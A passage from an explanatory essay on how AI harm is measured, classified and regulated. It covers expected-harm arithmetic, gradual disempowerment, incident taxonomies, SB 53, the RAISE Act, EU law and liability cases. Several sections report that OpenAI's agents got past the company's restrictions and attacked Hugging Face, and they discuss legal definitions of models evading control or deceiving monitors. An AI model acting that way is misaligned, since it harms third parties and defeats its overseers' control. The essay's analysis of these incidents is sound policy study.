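A common method is to multiply the probability of each harm by its size. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a chatbot that has a 1 per cent chance of giving wrong medical advice. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This figure is correct only if every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim.

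The expected toll of the first threat is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths. If the small harm is *s* times as bad as a death, the toll of the second is equivalent to 10,000,000 × *s* deaths. The two are equal when *s* is 0.001. If each person who dies loses 40 years of life, or about 14,600 days, a harm of this size is as bad as losing about 15 days.

If the small harm is as bad as losing half a day, it adds up to about 340 deaths, and the first threat is 29 times worse. If it is as bad as losing 30 days, it adds up to about 20,500 deaths, and the second threat is worse. Changing the other assumptions moves the break-even point:

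| Assumption | Loss per person at which the threats are equal |
|---|---|
| As above | 15 days |
| The chance of the disaster is 0.1 per cent | 1.5 days |
| The small harm happens every year for 20 years | 0.7 days a year |
| The disaster kills all 8 billion people | 320 years |
| The disaster kills everyone, but its chance is one in a million | 12 days |

With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, so even killing all ten million people in the other group would be less bad. Counting future generations would widen the gap. But with a one-in-a-million chance, the ranking again depends on how bad the small harm is. There is no record of past extinctions caused by AI from which to estimate the chance, so people who agree about everything else can still rank the two harms differently.

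The method also adds up small losses, so someone who thinks no number of lost evenings can outweigh a death will reject the second column. It counts a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths as being as bad as 10,000 certain deaths, although a government might pay extra to avoid losing a whole city.

Ranking research projects requires estimating how much each would reduce a threat, as well as how large the threat is. Suppose one project would lower the chance of the original disaster from 1 to 0.99 per cent, preventing 100 expected deaths. For the same money, another would halve the half-day harm, preventing the equivalent of about 170 deaths. The second project does more good even though the threat it addresses is 29 times smaller. Neglect therefore matters, because the first researchers on a problem can often make more progress than those who join after a thousand others.

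### Harm that accumulates

These calculations treat the disaster and the small harms as separate, but Kasirzadeh argues that small harms could combine into a disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the usual picture, in which a very capable AI suddenly destroys or cripples humanity. Under her "accumulative hypothesis", smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover until another event causes an irreversible collapse.

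Imagine a rumour that a large bank is about to fail. Normally the finance minister appears on television and depositors calm down. But after years of convincing fake videos, many depositors assume this broadcast is fake too and rush to withdraw their money. The bank fails, employers cannot pay their staff, and other banks come under suspicion. No single fake video did much damage, and the rumour would have done little harm if people had still trusted broadcasts.

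If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about catastrophes has reason to study misinformation, surveillance and job losses. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Until those are known, supporters of almost any research project could say that it prevents a step toward collapse, so the hypothesis would do little to help a funder choose between projects.

### Gradual disempowerment

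Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence that requires neither a sudden leap in AI's abilities nor an AI that seeks power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most of that work, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
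3. The systems then need people less, so people have less influence over them.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI pursues those results more effectively.
5. Losses in one system cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

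In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. A person can buy coffee because her work earns her money that growers, shippers and baristas want. If AI does her job and theirs, nobody has this reason to supply her with coffee unless she has another income. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

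Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people direct an entire economy that produces 100 units a year. Output later grows to 2,000 units, but people direct only a tenth of it, or 200 units. They are twice as rich as before but have lost control of nine-tenths of the economy, which is relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost three times as much, the 200 units buy only what 67 bought before. If this continued long enough, it would become absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

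*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single system or event causes the loss. Testing one model before release would therefore not prevent it. Much of the prevention would have to come after release, by shaping how society adopts AI and protecting people's ability to meet their needs.

Some critics question whether handing over decisions to AI would be bad. The forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI which shared their aims could decide better and even give them more effective control. Sienicki and Sienicki consider delegation an existential concern only when people permanently lose the means of changing the objectives, the rules or who is in charge. By this test, a city can let AI run its buses without existential concern if officials can overrule it.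 But the right to overrule the AI is little use if nobody remembers how to run the buses, so a gradual loss of skill could make harmless delegation dangerous.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with such problems as they emerge. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly expects people to keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes carry less force once a state no longer needs its citizens' work. That change would probably take time, because officials, judges and soldiers would first have to stop respecting elections or lose their jobs to AI.

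In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, models only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas in history people have organised, fought and changed course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that economic pressure would weaken political and cultural resistance. That explains why resistance might fail, but doesn't show that it must. Still, Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

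### How fast institutions change

How much time people have to resist depends partly on how quickly organisations adopt AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They think such a bottleneck should lead people to ask whether testing could safely go faster, and they criticise those who defend existing institutions for their own sake.

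They also regard making AI pursue the right aims as only one defence among many. They want society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. Kasirzadeh fears that small harms will wear away that resilience, so research on it could be worthwhile whether a disaster comes suddenly or gradually.

Slow adoption would give people time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but it would not reverse the incentives that cause it. Companies and governments can hand over work to AI one department at a time. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) fears a process of this kind, in which organisations rebuild human work around AI, more than he fears a rebellion. He thinks the unreliability of today's AI agents protects people from a sudden takeover for now, but that making AI reliable will mostly require this rebuilding, much as Waymo first ran its driverless taxis in a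 sunny suburb with roads on a grid.

### Tangible and intangible harm

Gradual harms are also difficult to record. Hoffmann and Frase developed their framework after CSET staff spent a year classifying about 100 reported AI incidents. They call harm tangible if a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards, as with a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. Intangible harm includes psychological harm, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to a reputation. Observers may see the cause and effects of intangible harm, but usually not the harm itself. If a child watches a violent video, someone may notice her crying, but the video could also harm a child who doesn't cry.

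One incident can cause both tangible and intangible harm. In 2018 journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority, using software, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell into debt, which is a tangible harm. The software also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, which is discrimination, an intangible harm.

Like the OECD, CSET separates actual from potential harm, but it also divides potential harm into near misses and less immediate dangers. It is a near miss if a self-driving car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear. If the crossing is empty, the fault is still a "harm issue" because it could injure someone later. When CSET's staff applied the framework to a database of news reports, they made these distinctions only for tangible harm, because the reports seldom gave enough detail to do so for intangible harm.

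The main reason for dividing tangible from intangible harm is that people agree more about whether tangible harm has occurred. CSET's staff disagreed, for instance, about a Scottish football match in 2020 at which an AI-powered camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some might call this an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered distress. But agreement that harm occurred doesn't show how serious it was. CSET's staff count scraped skin, for example, as tangible harm and a violation of human rights as intangible. The boundary isn't always clear either, as *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) also warns.

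A definition that is too wide fills records with trivial incidents such as scraped knees. Organisations may then report very different totals because they classify these incidents differently, and a rise in the total may be a poor measure of danger. A definition that is too narrow leaves out whole classes of victims. If the Dutch records listed only tangible harm, they would include the debts but not the discrimination. A narrow definition also makes prevention harder, because minor incidents can reveal a fault before it kills someone. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that effective prevention requires a better understanding of how AI use leads to harm in practice.

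Researchers have responded to these problems by producing many taxonomies of AI risk, at least 74 according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026). One way to avoid choosing between a wide and a narrow definition of harm is to record harms broadly and rate their severity separately. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* does this with 13 categories of harm, most of them based on CSET's, and five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. Users can set aside minor incidents without deleting them from the records. But the tracker rates individual incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers or the slow loss of a skill.

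## How the law defines harm and assigns responsibility without intent

A database can record every incident and let its users decide which ones matter. Lawmakers have to define harm more carefully, because the definition determines who must report an incident, pay a fine or compensate a victim. Recent laws in the United States and Europe define it very differently. None of them requires an AI system to have a body, and they deal with its lack of intent in several ways.

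### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

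- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, whether tangible or intangible

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
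- evades the control of its developer or user

The list covers help with weapons and several ways people might lose control of a model, but it leaves out many accidents. If engineers relied on a model's faulty calculation and their bridge collapsed, killing 500 people, the list would not cover the collapse, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, acted without oversight or evaded anyone's control. SB 53 also excludes harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. State officials must review the definition of a frontier model every year, but they need not review the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

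Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days. The term covers four kinds of event:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- death or bodily injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), alters them or steals them
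- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The threshold for reporting can therefore be much lower than that for a catastrophe. For example, an incident is reportable if a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks an arm as a result.

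### Conduct that would be a crime if a person did it

In California, murder generally requires malice, and theft requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property. If software has no intent, a law about murder or theft by AI might never apply. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering conduct that would be one of the listed crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". If an unsupervised agent tricks thousands of pensioners into sending it their savings, nobody has to prove that the agent intended to steal.

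SB 53 does not specify what knowledge and intent to attribute to the imagined human when judging an AI agent's conduct. Suppose an unsupervised agent at a chemical plant opens a valve and releases a gas that kills 60 people. A person who opened the valve to kill them would be a murderer, but one who opened it after misreading a gauge would not, though a prosecutor might bring a lesser charge.

A court could look at the agent's behaviour, as it does with human defendants, whose thoughts it cannot observe either. If the agent had disabled an alarm beforehand and kept the valve open after receiving reports of deaths, the comparison with murder would be plausible. If it had acted on a faulty sensor reading, the comparison would fail, and the 60 deaths might not count as a catastrophe under this part of the definition. Comparing conduct to a crime therefore works better for conduct that looks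 deliberate than for errors, which are one of the main ways a system without goals can kill people. This problem does not arise for cyberattacks, because SB 53 lists them without comparing them to a crime.

### New York's two versions

The original 2025 bill for New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It required more victims than SB 53 but covered many more crimes. An AI's unsupervised conduct counted if a human who did the same would have committed any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An agent that ignored repeated gas alarms might have met that test, since a human operator who did so could be guilty of reckless killing.

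The bill also addressed the sceptic's claim that the danger comes from people. If a person used a model to do harm, the developer's activities could still count as having caused it, provided that three conditions held:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities.
3. The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety procedures.

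A terrorist who gets help from a chatbot is still guilty of the attack. But under this rule his guilt would not clear a developer who had ignored warnings that the chatbot gave out such help.

The bill's definition of artificial intelligence also covered only systems with "human-defined objectives", which fits the view that every objective comes from people. California's definition, like the OECD's, covers "explicit or implicit objectives", so it also applies to a system whose objective nobody wrote down.

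New York's legislature then amended the law before it took effect. The amended act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. This lowers the number of victims needed from 100 to 51 and makes the list of crimes much shorter. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law firm Wiley quotes one possible difference from California's law, which is that evading control counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

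Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 bill. Only the state can enforce the act, so victims cannot sue under it.

### Deception without an intention to deceive

The states' reporting rules make intent relevant again by using the word "deceptive". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody, so only the fourth kind, which involves deception,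 could apply.

OpenAI's agents got past the company's restrictions, which might count as deceiving it. But Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on what an agent intends. The agents may simply have used every available means to complete their task. OpenAI had also designed the test to measure hacking ability, though not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident show a materially increased catastrophic risk, because better hacking tools fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

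They conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report. They also object to requiring proof of deception before a report, because regulators often need the report to tell whether a system deceived anyone. They want developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. This would mean more reports of trivial events, but the laws currently require only a date and a short description of each incident, so an extra report would take little work.

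### One death is enough in Europe

The EU's AI Act has no minimum number of victims and no list of crimes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
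- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, explains how the Commission would apply these words. Serious harm to health includes a stay in hospital and a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant everyday activities, but not one sleepless night. A disruption can be irreversible if it destroys equipment that would take years to replace, or essential records that nobody can reconstruct. Damage to property is serious if it makes the property unusable for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. A scratch that costs €800 to repair on a €20,000 car would therefore not be serious, because the car can still be driven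 and the loss is only 4 per cent of its price.

The Commission would require reports of fundamental rights infringements only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is credit-scoring software that excludes people with names from a certain region. If such software refused only one woman a loan because of her background, the refusal would probably not have to be reported.

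The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version since.

Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and within 2 if it disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it seems to apply to almost nothing yet, because a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the most consequential of the changes. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, lending and running an electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and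 medical devices.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but may not require developers to report similar incidents in future.

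### Causing harm through a doctor

The Commission's draft guidance uses a version of the but-for test, under which an incident causes harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The phrase settles Batman's case, because death from a heart attack and death from a cannonball are different harms in their concrete form. It does not help the woman with chest pain, who would have suffered the same damage in the same way if her husband had told her to wait.

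Causation may also be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on it and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers harm. The physician is the actuator, but the software is still a cause of the harm. This is the legal counterpart of the reply to premise 1.

The Commission limits this in two ways. It would exclude harm from unexpected user errors or from uses that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A regulator who took that description literally would not require a report on the video-ranking program, which injures viewers while working as designed.

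### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, is meant to compensate victims. It extends no-fault liability to software, so a manufacturer may have to pay even if it took every reasonable care. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the original proposal's reasoning that the rule should cover all movable goods, including software built into other products.

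A victim has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Nothing turns on what the manufacturer or the software intended. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists the only kinds of damage that qualify:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
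- damage to property, or its destruction
- destruction or corruption of data

The directive excludes property people use only for work and data they use professionally. If a faulty program wiped a woman's laptop, she could claim for lost family photographs but not for her company's accounts. The directive also does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves.

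These rules apply to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Each member state has to write the new directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other countries had drafts.

### Forty deaths and $600 million in damage

The differences are easiest to see in a single incident. Suppose an electricity company lets an agent built on a frontier model disconnect power lines, without supervision, to keep them from overheating. One winter night it misreads the load, cuts off part of a city for ten hours and overloads the lines still running. Forty people die, some because their breathing machines stop. Fire and ruined equipment cost $600 million, and businesses bear $500 million of that. Nobody else is seriously injured.

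| Definition | Does the incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | No. It falls short of both thresholds |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | Only if the developer or user lost control of the model |
| Critical harm (2025 RAISE bill) | No. It falls short of both thresholds |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Yes, because of the deaths alone |
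| Compensable damage (EU Product Liability Directive) | The deaths and up to $100 million of the damage, if a defect caused them |

The American thresholds are alternatives, so deaths and damage can't be added together to meet them. A disaster with 40 deaths and $600 million in damage meets neither the threshold of 51 deaths or serious injuries nor the threshold of $1 billion in damage. Another 11 serious injuries would meet the first, but the incident would still have to involve one of the listed kinds of conduct. It would probably fail the comparison with a human however many people died, because an operator who cut off the power after misreading the load would not be a murderer.

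SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and the fact that the agent was unsupervised does not necessarily mean that anyone had lost control of it. The company could argue that it chose to let the agent act alone and could have stopped it at any time. A regulator could reply that nobody was in a position to stop it that night. The developer might also have to report the incident if someone could show that it came from a foreseeable risk of a much larger blackout, because that risk would then have materialised on a smaller scale.

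Under the AI Act, the agent would be high-risk because it is a safety component in an electricity supply, but those rules do not apply until December 2027. The definition would cover the incident sooner if the underlying model were a general-purpose model whose developer already has to report. Under the Product Liability Directive, the victims' families could claim compensation, but the businesses would have to recover their $500 million another way, such as through insurance or a contract.

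### Harm that never adds up to an incident

The requirement of a single incident matters even more when harm is spread out. Suppose a chatbot's advice about medicines kills one user a month. After five years it has killed 60 people, more than SB 53's threshold, but no single incident has killed more than one. Each death would meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident if somebody linked it to the chatbot and the chatbot's provider was required to report. Each family could also claim under the Product Liability Directive if it could prove a defect. But a hospital might record each death as an accidental overdose, in which case nobody would report it and the family would not know it had a claim.

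Some slow harms fall outside all of these laws. When people gradually lose the ability to write or calculate without AI, nobody is injured, no property is damaged, and the loss has no specific date. The same is true when workers lose their jobs to AI, or when voters lose influence because the state no longer depends on their taxes. The Commission's draft also would not count ten million people each losing an evening's sleep as serious harm to their health.

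The AI Act has a category for some harms that many people share. A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms collective interests in several member states, so the category does not cover harms that break no law. The Commission gives the functioning of democratic institutions as an example of a collective interest. Its draft would require a report of a widespread infringement only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

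The omissions may be justified, because laws of this kind need an event that a company can date, describe and report. A government can respond to job losses through taxes, benefits and education without deciding which AI program caused them. But these statutes omit gradual disempowerment, so they are not a complete list of the harms AI can do.

### Risky agents without intentions

Reporting rules only require a company to provide information. Deciding who should pay for harm is harder, because many areas of law make liability depend on someone's state of mind. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), law professors at Yale, address this problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They accept premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do, at least for present systems. They also accept that responsibility lies with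 the people who design, deploy and use a program, but they argue that neither point makes the program safe.

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many legal rules hold someone liable only if the one who caused the harm had a certain intention or knowledge.
2. An AI program has neither.
3. If courts applied those rules literally, a company could escape liability by having a program do what it used to pay a person to do.
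4. Courts already have standards that don't depend on an actual state of mind. They can require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that someone intended the foreseeable consequences of an action.
5. Courts should therefore hold AI programs to such objective standards, which in practice means holding the people and companies behind them to those standards.

"Agent" here means roughly what it means in law, someone who acts on another's behalf. If a company's delivery driver injures a pedestrian, the company usually has to pay. It would be odd if the company no longer had to pay after replacing the driver with software.

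The argument would change defamation law. In the United States, a politician who sues over a false statement has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without this rule, fear of lawsuits might keep people from discussing public affairs. A chatbot that invents a criminal conviction for a senator has neither knowledge nor recklessness, so the rule might always protect its maker. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no freedom of speech to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They would treat the chatbot like a defectively designed product, which would give each company that helped produce it a reason to reduce the risk.

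They take a similar approach to copyright. Courts would ask whether the company had taken a series of reasonable steps to prevent infringement, rather than whether each of a system's outputs infringed someone's rights. A company that had taken those steps would be protected.

An objective standard still requires a judgment about what was foreseeable, which can be difficult with AI. Bellot, Richens and Everitt showed that past behaviour often cannot determine what a system will do in a new setting. A company could cite that result to argue that nobody could have predicted the particular failure. A victim could also cite it against the company, because a developer who knows that it cannot predict a system's behaviour can foresee that something may go wrong. Courts would have to decide how precisely a company needs to foresee a harm, which Ayres and Balkin's argument does not settle.

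### Reasonable care or strict liability

A company's liability also depends on which objective standard a court chooses. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. One safeguard costs $2 million a year and lowers the chance to 2 per cent. This prevents an expected loss of 0.03 × $100 million = $3 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. A second safeguard costs $4 million a year and would lower the chance from 2 to 0.5 per cent, preventing an expected loss of only $1.5 million a year. A court would probably not call a company careless for doing without it.

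Under either rule, the company has a reason to buy only the cheaper safeguard. If an accident happens anyway, the victims bear the loss under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability. The rule can also determine whether the company uses the agent at all. If the agent earns $3 million a year, the company makes $1 million under negligence after paying for the safeguard. Under strict liability it also expects to pay 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million a year in damages, so it loses $1 million and does better to switch the agent off. Strict liability also spares victims from having to find out which safeguards the company considered and rejected.

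American courts already apply strict liability to activities they call ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives. These activities are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. People who set off explosives can be liable for the harm even though explosives have no goals. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should also treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous.

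However, a company cannot pay more in compensation than it owns. If an accident would cost $10 trillion, a company worth $1 trillion has no financial reason to worry about the remaining $9 trillion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil therefore proposes that when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. The developer would then pay in advance for harm it could never compensate afterwards. But the court would need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts disagree widely about such estimates.

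Strict liability would not suit every kind of software. A doctor who uses an AI system to check for drug interactions may save many more patients than the system's errors harm. If the maker must pay for all the harm those errors cause but can charge little for the benefits, it may withdraw the system, and more patients may die.

### Companies run by software

James Lewis says that machines have instructions, not intent, and wants people to blame whoever gave the instructions. Ayres and Balkin's proposal fits that view because it would always make the company behind a program liable. The proposal is harder to apply if nobody is clearly behind the program.

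Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue in *Law could recognize nonhuman AI-led corporate entities* (2023) that the legal system may be readier for AI agents than many people think, since an AI could come to run a company that no human directs. They see advantages in giving an AI this kind of legal form, because people it harmed would then have a defined target for legal action.

The law attributes intent to companies, which have no minds, by treating a human employee's state of mind as the company's. If a sales director knowingly lies to customers, a court can treat the lie as the company's fraud. A company run by software might have no employee whose state of mind a court could use this way. The court would then have to infer intent from what the software did or apply an objective standard that doesn't require intent.

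A court could hold a company run by software liable without deciding whether the software has a mind. But the company might own very little, and if its creators could move its profits elsewhere, a victim could win a lawsuit and receive nothing. Giving an AI a legal form would help victims only if the law also required it to hold insurance or enough money to pay, or let victims sue the people who set it up.

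### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have begun to deal with these questions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, along with the company's founders and Google.

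The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' messages as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She also treated Character.AI as a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app's design, rather than claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed.

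Judge Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the claims for negligence and defective design proceed. Those claims do not require anyone to have meant to harm Sewell, which is the approach Ayres and Balkin recommend. The order did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused his death. To prove causation at trial, Garcia would have needed evidence of what would have happened if he had never used the app, or had used a safer version of it.

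In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before trial, so neither a jury nor an appeal court ruled on her claims. Other judges may follow Judge Conway's reasoning but do not have to. Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankrupt company may be unable to pay in full if more victims come forward, which is a weakness of relying on compensation alone.

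### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit is only weeks old, and the state has yet to prove this.

The allegation concerns what OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented, so California doesn't need to show that the agents wanted to attack anyone. Arguing that software has no goals would hardly help OpenAI, because it would direct attention to the people who built and tested it. A more promising defence would be that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did. The attack injured nobody, so the state's reporting law may not have covered it, but the state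 has still sued over it.

Laws and judgments show whom a society blames and which losses it considers serious enough to act on, but they don't measure how likely those losses are. A ruling for California would make OpenAI responsible for one attack, but a ruling against the state would not show that such attacks are rare. When New York lowered its threshold for a catastrophe from 100 victims to 51, more incidents could qualify, but frontier models did not become more likely to kill anyone. Estimating the likelihood requires other evidence, some of which may come from reporting laws. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies involved.

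## Case reports and incident records

Until California publishes its first summary, most evidence of actual harm will come from public inquiries, court papers, company disclosures and news reports. Two of the best-documented cases involve software far simpler than today's AI. They are still relevant to the sceptical argument, because its premises about bodies and wants apply to any program.

### Horizon, an accounting program

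In September 1999 the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should hold. It controlled no machinery and had no goals of its own.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, sometimes produced shortfalls when no money was missing. Suppose a branch takes in £3,000 and a fault records the payment twice. Its records then show that the branch should have £6,000, and the postmaster, who runs the branch, appears to have lost £3,000. The Inquiry estimated that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation.

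Between a false figure and a conviction came a series of human decisions:

1. Before the roll-out, some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, discovered that Horizon could show false losses and gains. The Post Office installed it anyway.
2. Postmasters began to complain almost immediately. The Post Office kept insisting that the data was reliable, although a number of its staff knew or should have known that it could be wrong.
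3. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the postmaster liable for it. It suspended thousands of postmasters and ended many of their contracts.
4. In England and Wales, the Post Office itself prosecuted people until 2013, using Horizon's figures to prove that money had gone missing.
5. Many defence lawyers probably advised their clients to plead guilty to false accounting, because a conviction for theft would be likely to mean prison.
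6. Courts accepted the figures. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, which was hard for a postmaster to do.
7. After a conviction, the Post Office often went back to court to recover the supposed loss. Some postmasters went bankrupt as a result.

By the but-for test, the software's error and the Post Office's decisions both caused the convictions. The false figure was the reason for each later step in this list, and without it the Post Office would have had no missing money to ask about. A sceptic could argue that the danger came from people, since someone could have prevented the harm at every step. Williams does blame people at the Post Office and Fujitsu, and calls their behaviour "wholly unacceptable", but the convictions still depended on the software's error.

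The case also shows that having people check a program's output does little good if they don't compare it with another source. A pharmacist who looks up the usual dose can check the chatbot's answer against it. The Post Office's investigators treated Horizon's figures as the evidence, so adding investigators would not have made the figures more reliable.

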